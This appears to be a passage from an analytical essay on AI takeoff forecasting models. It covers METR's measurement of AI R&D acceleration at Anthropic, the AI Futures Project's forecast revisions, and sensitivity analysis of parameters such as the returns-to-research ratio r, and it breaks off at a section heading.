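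Two forecasters can also agree on a date for incompatible reasons. One might think an Automated Coder is ten doublings away at a constant pace, while the other thinks it is fifty doublings away, with each taking 10 percent less time than the last. Both would forecast about 40 months. They would disagree about the effect of a policy that slows growth in the first year, but no one could tell that from the date alone.

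### Disputes over things that look measurable

The model depends heavily on how much AI currently contributes to AI research, which should be measurable. The most thorough attempt to measure it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used an index that combines many benchmark scores, and found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

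Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model, was 1.7 times, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that a single model had jumped ahead and the rate of progress had not changed. Outsiders therefore depend on what Anthropic lets them see to estimate this parameter. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help competitors.

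The estimate also depends on how METR treats the benchmarks, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

A takeoff model needs the part of this acceleration that AI caused. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and tentatively put AI's share at about 80 percent. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, the figure that the AI Futures Project adopted. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the overall figure is 1.4, and 1.1 to 2.5 across METR's full range. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project often uses, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026. METR's report could therefore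 mean that AI is speeding up research far more than he thought, or that he was about right. The central estimate favours the first reading, but it combines an uncertain measurement of the overall speed-up with a guess about AI's share.

Anthropic has tied one of its safety thresholds to this number. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), the company crosses the threshold when its progress is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's report as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. The company had said a few days earlier that it might do so imminently.

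In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. The following month, one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

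The two companies may differ, and they use different indexes. But each is also estimating how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody observes. If AI's contribution grew while progress from other sources slowed, the index would rise at a steady rate and wouldn't show AI's help. METR's higher figure could instead overstate AI's contribution, because some of the acceleration METR credits to AI may have another cause that it did not find. METR thought that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

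Even the length of task that AI can handle differs greatly between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with the lengths of research task that models completed inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If time horizons double every four months, a 32-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months of progress. A constant gap would delay every forecast date by the same amount. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that modellers who use benchmarks have both the starting point and the growth rate wrong.

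Training compute seems the easiest quantity for a company to measure, since it can count its chips and hours, but outsiders have to estimate it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

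An error in the estimated growth of training compute also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold in a year. A modeller who believes training compute grew fivefold will attribute the remaining factor of two to better algorithms, whereas if training compute only doubled, algorithms improved fivefold. Both versions fit the past equally well, but they give very different forecasts of what happens if the supply of chips stops growing.

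### What moved the forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions and the reasons for them, so readers can separate the effect of new data from the effect of new equations.

| Revision | Change in the forecast | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation moves three to five years later | New equations for AI's effect on research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Lifland) | New time horizon data and one revised guess |
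| August 2026 | Automated Coder moves to November 2027 (Kokotajlo) and January 2030 (Lifland) | New ways to anchor the model and small changes to parameters |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher becomes likely in 2027 | METR's acceleration estimate |

The largest shift in the forecast date of coding automation came from changes to the model's equations. The earlier model, published with *AI 2027*, assumed that AI would speed up research considerably before it could do all the coding. The new equations implied less of a speed-up, and the forecasters said that these improvements changed their views more than new evidence had. Monte Carlo runs of the old model could not reflect doubt about its equations, so the shift of three to five years roughly indicates how much uncertainty the published ranges left out.

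Most of the April change in the forecast came from data. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and both led to the shorter doubling time. Over ten doublings, going from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the forecast by 15 months. Kokotajlo's change to the required time horizon shortens it by about six more. He was responding to evidence of a sort, since a new model had impressed him, but another forecaster could have used the same model and left the number alone.

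The August forecasts differ widely even though they share a set of equations. Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80 percent range was June 2027 to October 2070, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2027 to January 2050. They had chosen different parameter values, and each then adjusted the model's output by hand for things it left out. The late ends of their ranges are up to 40 years apart, but the early ends are within five months of each other, so the disagreement matters less than the medians suggest for a government that wants to be ready for the early cases.

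Kokotajlo found it striking that anchoring the model to time horizons, uplift or revenue gave him nearly the same date, though he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

In November, Lifland and colleagues had to account for a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which was very unlikely under the model. They kept the equations and parameter ranges but discarded every run that did not match this speed-up. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the first filter had favoured runs in which AI's contribution was growing faster than that. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

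Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but very few runs had shown such a large speed-up. The runs that remained came from unusual combinations of parameter values, and the selection relied on one disputed measurement. The forecasters considered several explanations for the model's error, some of which would change its parameters and others its equations, but could not decide between them. This is the identification problem again, since one surprising measurement can show that a model is wrong without showing which part is wrong.

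Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, drew milder conclusions from the same report. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and warned that small differences in acceleration can move the dates a lot. He also thought many people were revising their views in one jump that they should have made months earlier, when the companies were already describing faster progress.

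### Open guesses and hidden ones

One objection to a model with this many guesses is that nobody should use it. A physicist who writes under the name titotal raised this objection in June 2025 against the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. titotal wrote that people in physics want a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before they base decisions on it, and that this one had neither. Many different curves fitted the time horizon data. When titotal ran the model backwards, it matched neither the past time horizons nor a plausible history of AI's effect on research. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, saying that precise yearly predictions would make people overconfident, and advised them to look for plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

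The AI Futures Project accepted some of this criticism. A programming error caused much of the failure to match the past. Fixing it moved the median arrival of a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder) by nine months. Further corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, brought the total change to 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The group agreed that many curves fit the data, but still thought that the time horizon's doubling time would probably shrink.

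The *Response* argues that people should still use a model, because the alternative is "vibes", and modelling combined with vibes is better than vibes alone. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The cost comes early and the benefits arrive over a whole career, so the decision depends on when AI might do a lawyer's work. Someone who enrols but refuses to estimate that date has in effect assumed that it is far off. The group also compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which military planners use even though no game predicts how the war would go.

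The exchange is good evidence for part of this argument. titotal could find the programming error because the code was public, and the group could then work out how many months it had shifted the forecast. An error of the same size in a private hunch would probably have gone unnoticed. Similarly, after November's surprise, the forecasters knew how badly they had misjudged AI's effect on research because they had published a distribution with a probability for it.

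The model's dates are not necessarily more accurate than informed intuition, and the record so far is mixed. Lifland had distrusted the 2025 model and expected a superhuman coder in 2030, while the model's date was December 2028. In August 2026 he still thought his own date looked better. By November he expected AI to automate all of AI research, a harder milestone, during 2027. If he is right, the uncorrected model of April 2025 was closer than either the corrected one or his 2030 estimate. That would be partly luck, since nobody defends the bug in it, which is a reason not to judge a model by whether a single date comes true.

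titotal's standard is reasonable for a decision that can wait for better evidence, and a precise date from the 2025 model was a poor basis for any decision that depended on that precision. Where waiting is itself a choice with consequences, the modellers have the better argument. Lifland agreed with the advice to plan for extreme uncertainty but thought it meant little without numbers. Someone who considers AI equally likely to match human experts in each of the next thousand years is extremely uncertain and has almost no reason to prepare now. Someone who gives even modest weight to what AI companies expect is also very uncertain, and has a good deal to do this year.

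## Finding the parameters that decide the result

Levins' third objection was that even if a model with too many parameters could be solved, the answer would be a formula too complicated to mean anything to us. A takeoff simulation instead gives a distribution, for example a median of 40 months to the Automated Coder with a standard deviation of 13. This is readable, but it doesn't show which parameters the result depends on. Uncertainty about one parameter might account for nearly all of the spread, or small uncertainties about thirty parameters might add up to it. In the first case a government could fund a study of that parameter, but in the second no single study would help much.

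Modellers recover this information with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty of the output. They need only a program they can run many times, not a formula.

### One parameter at a time

The simplest method starts with a best guess for every parameter. The modeller moves one parameter to each end of its range, records how much the result changes, then resets the parameter and repeats this for the next. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of the method's use in investment decisions, reports that most non-specialists think sensitivity analysis means only this.

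Kokotajlo did something similar in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). With his parameters, the model's date for the Automated Coder was 2029. When he made the time horizon's doubling time constant instead of shrinking and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. When he also set that constant doubling time to about four months, the date moved back to 2030. He then doubted that he should have kept the other parameters the same, because someone who expects a constant doubling time probably means something different by "time horizon" and would set a different threshold for the Automated Coder.

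Parameters can also combine in ways that this method misses. In the earlier case, ten doublings start at four months and get 10 percent shorter each time, so the Automated Coder arrives after 26 months. Raising the number of doublings to fifty adds 14 months, and so does keeping all ten at four months. A modeller who tested each change separately would report two modest effects, but making both changes adds 174 months.

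One-at-a-time tests also leave most combinations of values unexplored. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery simulation, explains this geometrically. If each parameter's range is one side of a box, all the tests lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two parameters, the ball is a circle that covers 79 percent of a square. With ten, it fills a quarter of one percent of the box. With the 33 parameters that METR counted in the AI Futures Model, it fills about two parts in ten million billion. The tests cover even less than this, since they lie on a few lines through the ball.

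### Sharing out the uncertainty

Variance-based analysis avoids this problem by varying all the parameters together. It usually relies on two measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order index of an input X is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result, and E[Y|X] is its average when X has a particular value and everything else varies. The index is close to 0 if that average hardly changes with X, and 1 if X alone determines the result. The index is also the share of the variance in Y that learning X exactly would remove, on average.

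The total index includes the effects that X has in combination with other inputs:

T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] / Var(Y)

The total index of an input X is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if somebody learned every input except X. If that index is close to zero, a modeller can fix X at any plausible value with almost no effect on the result.

For example, suppose the time to a milestone is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the months each one takes. The number of doublings has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the months per doubling have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are independent. For a given number of doublings, the average time is 4 months times that number, so the variance of this average is 4² × 3², or 144. The same calculation for the months per doubling gives 10² × 0.5², or 25. The interaction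 between the two adds 3² × 0.5², or 2.25.

| Source of uncertainty | Variance (months squared) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of doublings needed | 144 | 84% |
| Months per doubling | 25 | 15% |
| Interaction between them | 2.25 | 1% |

The standard deviation of the forecast is 13.1 months. Refining the trend line until the months per doubling were known perfectly would reduce it only to 12.1, while learning the number of doublings would reduce it to 5.2. But the number of doublings depends on what an Automated Coder requires, which nobody knows how to measure. Sensitivity analysis can show which information would be valuable, but that information may be impossible to get.

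Interactions can be much larger than 1 percent. In the earlier example, if ten and fifty doublings are equally likely, and so are the constant and the shrinking doubling time, each input has a first-order index of 37 percent. Their interaction accounts for the remaining 26 percent, so each input has a total index of 63 percent.

The shares depend on the ranges that the modeller chose. If the number of doublings had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, the months per doubling would account for 61 percent of the variance, and the advice about what to measure would reverse. A modeller who is overconfident about a parameter will give it too narrow a range and so underestimate how much it matters.

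The indices also depend on which result the modeller analyses. Suppose a rule sets AI companies back by one doubling. In the simple model, the delay equals the number of months per doubling, so that parameter accounts for all the uncertainty about the rule's effect but only 15 percent of the uncertainty about the arrival date. If a rule instead added a month to every doubling, the delay would depend only on the number of doublings. Anyone advising on a policy therefore needs indices calculated for the policy's effect, because a ranking calculated for the arrival date may put the wrong parameter first.

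Another problem is that arrival dates have infinite variance in some models. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which AI improvements arrive faster as AI gets better, provided that a growth exponent is above zero. If the exponent might be only just above zero, the average wait for an explosion is infinite, even though an explosion eventually happens whenever the exponent is above zero. The variance is then infinite too, so the Sobol indices of the date are undefined. Even when the variance is finite, a few runs that end in the 22nd century can dominate it. The indices would then mostly identify the causes of very late arrivals, but a government is more likely to worry about early ones. Asking whether the milestone arrives before 2030 avoids both problems, because a yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0, has a variance of at most a quarter.

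### What the published analyses found

The best-known takeoff models have had surprisingly little sensitivity analysis. Epoch AI, which programmed Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published an analysis of which parameters matter most alongside 10,000 Monte Carlo runs, but described that analysis as "superficial" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The GATE paper has no chapter on sensitivity analysis and leaves users to change the parameters themselves.

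The AI Futures Project has published a basic analysis of its original model. The Automated Coder's arrival date depended most on whether the time horizon's doubling time shrinks, how long a doubling takes now, and what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depended most on how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. This ranking applies less well to the current version, because Lifland and colleagues now give the most weight to the growth of uplift.

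With Lifland's median parameters, the December 2025 model changed the group's forecast by five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also breaks this change down by cause. It attributes about two years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research, and about one year each to revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments. A reader can dispute any of these causes without knowing the equations. The split is approximate because, when changes interact, the size of each depends on the order in which the modeller makes them.

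METR used a better method on its eight-parameter model, varying one parameter while drawing the others at random. This shows the parameter's typical effect instead of its effect at one fixed set of values for the others. Two parameters mattered much more than the rest. One is how quickly research gets harder, and the other is how much effective compute has to grow for AI to go from automating half of AI research to automating 73 percent of it. METR's median date for 99 percent automation was in 2032, and both parameters had to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036.

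METR also explained why the date in this model doesn't depend heavily on how much research relies on labour as opposed to computing power, though that parameter looks important. Both are growing fast, so progress is quick whichever matters more. Levins thought a computed answer could not give this sort of reason. The explanation also indicates when the result would fail, because the balance between labour and computing power should matter much more if a government stopped the growth of one of them.

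*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the fullest analysis. It models whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed human staff, and in the model it can if two conditions hold. Each doubling of research effort has to cut the computing power AI needs by enough to more than double the amount of AI labour. The share of research that only people can do also has to shrink fast enough that they don't hold up the rest. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1, and the best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

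Both conditions held in 49 percent of the Monte Carlo draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The first-order indices show what the yes-or-no answer depended on:

| Input | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI's efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| How quickly long tasks become rare | 2% |
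| How well some research tasks substitute for others | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth in the time horizon | 0% |

Learning every input except efficiency would remove 24 percent of the uncertainty. The remaining 76 percent is the total index for efficiency, and 31 points of it come from efficiency's interactions with other inputs. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

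Parameters with small indices in the table can still matter in combination. With the other parameters at Tadepalli's best estimates, moving the figure for long tasks to the bottom of its range lowers the capability return to about 1.4. Moving substitution between tasks to the bottom of its range has nearly the same effect. Neither change alone prevents an explosion, so testing one parameter at a time would make both seem unimportant. Together they lower the return to about 0.5, which rules out an explosion.

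Growth in the time horizon accounts for almost nothing here, although time-horizon parameters dominated the AI Futures Project's ranking. The two results are compatible because Tadepalli asks whether an explosion happens, while the AI Futures Project asks when a milestone arrives. Tadepalli also gives time-horizon growth a narrow range, and even its lowest value leaves the capability return at 2.8. An index describes an input's role in one model with one set of ranges, so it cannot show how much that input matters in the world.

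Tadepalli's advice to measure efficiency first is still sensible, because existing estimates range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. Tadepalli pools them into a range of roughly 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, which gives almost no weight to the lowest estimate, but if that estimate were right, there would be no explosion in the model. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and any research taste beyond the human level, so a sensitivity analysis of the model can't rank them. Yet the AI Futures Project expects research taste to drive an explosion if there is one.

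### When unmeasured parameters do no harm

Levins assumed that biologists would have to measure a model's parameters before using its predictions. Later work in cell biology gives a good reason to doubt this. Cell biologists simulate networks of chemical reactions with dozens of rate constants, few of which anyone has measured. They adjust all the constants together until the simulation reproduces the chemical changes measured in real cells. Very different sets of constants often fit about equally well and can still give almost the same prediction for a new experiment.

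In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues looked for this pattern in 17 models and found it in all of them. They calculated how strongly each combination of parameters affects a model's behaviour, a quantity called an eigenvalue. A few combinations had large effects, and the eigenvalues of the rest decreased evenly over many powers of ten. If one combination's eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another's, the data determine its value a thousand times less precisely. Gutenkunst and his colleagues called such models sloppy and argued that focusing on parameter values may be an inefficient way to build a useful model.

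A takeoff model could be sloppy in the same way, because past data can determine how fast effective compute grew without showing how much of the growth came from training computation and how much from algorithms. A forecast that assumes both trends continue needs only the total growth, so it can be precise. But a policymaker who asks what would happen if a government froze training computation needs a forecast based on the algorithms' share alone, and that forecast will be unreliable if the data don't determine the share.

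Sloppiness therefore helps only when the modeller has data on the behaviour to be predicted, or on something that depends on the same combinations of parameters. Cell biologists can get such data by running another experiment, but AI modellers have not yet seen a takeoff. METR thought it probably couldn't test its model against the past either, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. The closest they have to such data is the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic in October 2026. The AI Futures Project discarded the simulation runs that did not match that measurement. This fits the parameters together, as the biologists do, but to one disputed number instead of many measurements.

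More data will arrive as AI does more of the research, though perhaps too late to be much use. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell a steady pace from an accelerating one. If each improvement raises capability by a tenth and the growth exponent has their illustrative value, their formula gives roughly 30 improvements for an error rate of 5 percent. By then, well over half the expected time to the explosion would have passed. This assumes an ideal observer who knows the initial pace and sees every improvement on the day it happens, whereas outsiders see occasional product releases.

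### What a slider can teach

The Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all have websites where anyone can change the parameters and see how the graphs change. Epoch AI hopes the Full Takeoff Model's site will help people develop their intuitions about AI development. GATE's users can also switch a few mechanisms on or off, such as investors' uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. The AI Futures Project made five main sliders for its model's most influential parameters and put the rest in an advanced menu.

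A slider lets the reader test one parameter at a time by hand. This is a good way to find out whether a disagreement about a parameter matters, because two people can enter both their values and see whether the date moves. Sceptics can also replace a guess they dislike. But most users will try only a few of the possible combinations, starting from the modeller's defaults, so they can easily miss interactions between parameters.

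Moving a slider in the Full Takeoff Model can give a misleading result. Suppose a user decides that automating the hardest tasks will take 1,000 times more effective compute than the default, and adjusts the settings so that automating the easiest 20 percent takes as much as before. The model then predicts that AI will automate 6 percent of tasks about two and a half years earlier. This happens because of a shortcut in the code, though a user could easily invent an economic reason for it. A single number sets the spacing between easy and hard tasks across the whole range, so stretching the range above 20 percent also stretches it below. As a result, the effective compute needed to automate 5 percent of tasks falls to about a twelfth of what it was, even though the user's belief about the hardest tasks is no reason to think the easiest ones are easier.

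Understanding the model therefore takes more than watching the graph move. Someone who understands it should be able to predict, before moving the slider, which way the date will go and roughly how far, and then explain the change by something that happens in AI companies or the economy. METR's account of labour and computing power meets this standard. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether visitors to these websites can predict and explain the results in this way, though it would be inexpensive to ask them for a prediction before showing them the graph.

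## Models with fewer parameters, and results that several models share

Levins proposed two remedies for models with too many parameters, and takeoff modellers have tried both. The first is to replace many low-level quantities with a few sufficient parameters. The second is to put more trust in a result if several models with different simplifications all produce it.

### One number for takeoff

The best candidate for a sufficient parameter is a ratio that modellers call r. It determines whether AI research can keep speeding itself up without more chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it from an equation much like the AI Futures Model's:

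dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here S is the efficiency of software, E is the amount of research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as much labour produces only twice the progress, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to S. Substituting this into the equation gives

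dS/dt = k·S^(1 + λ − β)

where k is a constant. Dividing by S gives a growth rate of k·S^(λ − β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Since r is λ/β, growth accelerates when r exceeds 1 and fades when r is below 1. If β is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by 15 percent, so five doublings double it. If r is 0.8, five doublings halve it. The last stage of the AI Futures Model has the same form, with the improvement in research taste taking the place of λ.

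A policymaker can follow this argument in a few minutes, unlike a model with 33 parameters. As Levins warned, though, a sufficient parameter loses information. The ratio r shows whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1.2 and β is 1, r is 1.2 and the growth rate doubles after five doublings of S. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the growth rate doubles only after twenty doublings of S.

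Measuring r is also difficult. Chan and his co-authors rely on estimates that Ho and Whitfill made for Epoch AI from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38. Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. At the bottom of the widest interval, progress would slow from the start.

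The historical estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make their r too high. They counted researchers using the author lists of published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and including those could raise r.

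The derivation omits several things that could stop the acceleration, above all the computing power that experiments need. Suppose labour and computing power contribute equally to research, and a company has a fixed number of chips. Doubling the labour then multiplies research effort by only 1.4. This halves the effective λ, so r falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the explosion disappears. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Training runs that last three months or more, a shortage of data, or a few tasks that AI cannot do could also hold up progress.

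The equation also sets no upper limit on software efficiency. With β at 1, r at 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, doubling times shrink so quickly that software becomes infinitely efficient in less than three years. Since that is impossible, r must fall below 1 at some point, but the equation can't be used to predict when.

Evans, Grimm and colleagues (2013), in *Do simple models lead to generality in ecology?*, would call this a demonstration model. It shows that a process is enough to produce an effect, but not that the process has that effect in any particular system. Their group included both Orzack, who had attacked Levins' account of robustness, and Weisberg, who had defended it. They warned against using demonstration models to make specific predictions, and one of their examples is rabies in European foxes. A simple model suggested that vaccinating 70 percent of foxes would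 eradicate the disease, and governments designed their programmes around that figure for about 30 years. But in some places rabies had disappeared with as few as 50 percent immunised. Vaccinating more foxes than necessary costs money, and using r to set a date for a policy could be a similar mistake with larger consequences.

### Four parameters and many guesses

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use r to forecast how much progress software alone would bring if computing power stayed fixed. Their forecast starts with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

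The program has four lines. In each cycle it doubles the efficiency of software, adds the time this took, works out how long the next doubling will take, and lowers r slightly. By the time software cannot get any better, r has fallen to zero. The user supplies four numbers:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
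| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress from doubling the labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

r already allows for the fixed supply of computing power. A year of progress means the amount of progress that better software and more computing power together have recently produced in a year. The Monte Carlo runs gave a chance of about 60 percent that AI would make at least three years of progress within one year, and about 20 percent that it would make at least ten. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers to trust at most one significant figure.

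The program is short enough that a reader can find out where its answer comes from. With every parameter at its median, r drops below 1 after eight doublings, and progress peaks about 16 percent above its initial pace and then slows. The first year brings about 26 doublings, or a little over three years of progress, whereas a constant pace would have brought 32. At these settings, the three years of progress come from the eightfold jump at the beginning, and the feedback that defines the explosion slightly reduces the total. If the initial speed-up is 2 instead of 8 and nothing else changes, the first year brings only about one year of progress. The most dramatic runs differ because they combine a high r with a lot of room for improvement.

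The initial speed-up therefore needs good evidence, but there is little available. In a survey used as one source, five AI researchers guessed that such an AI would speed up overall progress 2 to 20 times. Other methods suggested that software would improve 5 to 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 as a conservative estimate, because earlier AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

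Davidson and Houlden adjusted their estimate of r five times. They started from Epoch AI's finding that when the number of researchers in computer vision doubled, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times. They doubled this to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because easy improvements will have run out by the time such an AI exists. Each step has a reason, but the result is close to the threshold of 1, and without the first adjustment r would be below 1 even before the last reduction.

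The estimate of the room for improvement is even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden listed seven ways in which AI might learn more efficiently than a person, such as having better data and being free of the physical constraints on a brain. They guessed a range for the gain from each and multiplied them, which gave a total of 4 to 14 factors of ten. They lowered the top of that range to 10 in case some of the gains overlapped, then added 2 to 6 factors of ten for the gap between the first such AI and human efficiency.

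One reader objected online that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. Davidson and Houlden had guessed that fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning might be worth a factor of 3 to 30, and the reader asked why the factor could not be 300 or 3 million. The reader also argued that a 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation would make people think there was more evidence than there was.

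Davidson replied that the model was very simple and that the paper was long because it approached each parameter from several directions. Removing the simulation would have made the reasoning harder to check without improving the guesses. He accepted that the room for improvement was especially uncertain, and that a wider range would have put more probability on a very large explosion. He added warnings to the paper and dropped the word "exactly" from its description of what it estimated.

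As Davidson argues, a short program makes it easier to see how each guess affects the result. But the reader is right that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a modeller has assumed. The AI Futures Model has far more parameters partly because it shows separately guesses that Davidson and Houlden combined before entering them in their model. Levins' complaint about vague parameters applies to both models. Using a sufficient parameter answers that complaint only if someone can measure the parameter directly.

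### METR's eight parameters

METR's Thomas Kwa tried a different kind of simplification in February 2026. He took the AI Futures Model, removed the parts he trusted least, and spent about 15 hours on what remained. Its main equation is

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to computing power. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so if AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The share f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

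The modeller has to supply values for eight parameters. Four are how fast algorithms are improving, what share of tasks AI can already do, how quickly research staff will grow, and how quickly computing power will grow. The other four are how fast automation rises with effective compute, the combined return to labour and computing power, labour's share of that return, and β. METR describes the values as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around.

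The model doesn't use time horizons, because METR thinks nobody has defined them well enough to support a forecast. It also omits research taste, the possibility of AI doing all the research, and the ability to make up for a slow task by doing more of another. METR regards most of these choices as conservative. An exception is that the equation sets no limit on how much progress extra computing power can produce.

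In this model, software cannot keep accelerating by itself. Once AI does nearly everything, doubling S multiplies the labour available for each remaining task by 2^v, where v is the speed of automation. The effective return to better software is then αv, so r is αv/β. In METR's ranges, α is at most 0.35, v is at most 0.67, and β is at least 0.3, so r can be no higher than about 0.78. METR's assumptions therefore rule out an explosion, whichever values the simulation draws from those ranges.

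The median date for 99 percent automation was nevertheless late 2032, or mid-2032 in another passage of the same note. Most of the simulated progress comes from growth in computing power. With the parameters in the middle of their ranges, automating 99 percent of tasks multiplies research output by only about 2.6, yet METR's simulations show output rising between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. The simulations show that very capable AI could arrive by the mid-2030s even if AI never chooses experiments better than people do, provided the supply of chips keeps growing.

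The late 2032 date now looks too late. With the same middle values, METR's model estimates that in November 2026 AI does a little over half of research tasks and makes research about 1.2 times as fast. METR's study of Anthropic that month implied a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which the model would produce only if AI were already doing about 92 percent of the tasks. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

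Anthropic's figures also suggest that automation is rising faster than METR's model predicts. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision grew from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This is a stricter measure than f, so the levels aren't comparable, but in the model f takes ten months to go from about 38 to about 56 percent. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's figures and estimated that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in late 2027. This evidence doesn't refute METR's model, because the speed-up at Anthropic could be as low as 1.1, which the model can easily match, and the last few percent of tasks may be much harder to automate than the rest.

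### Splitting research taste in two

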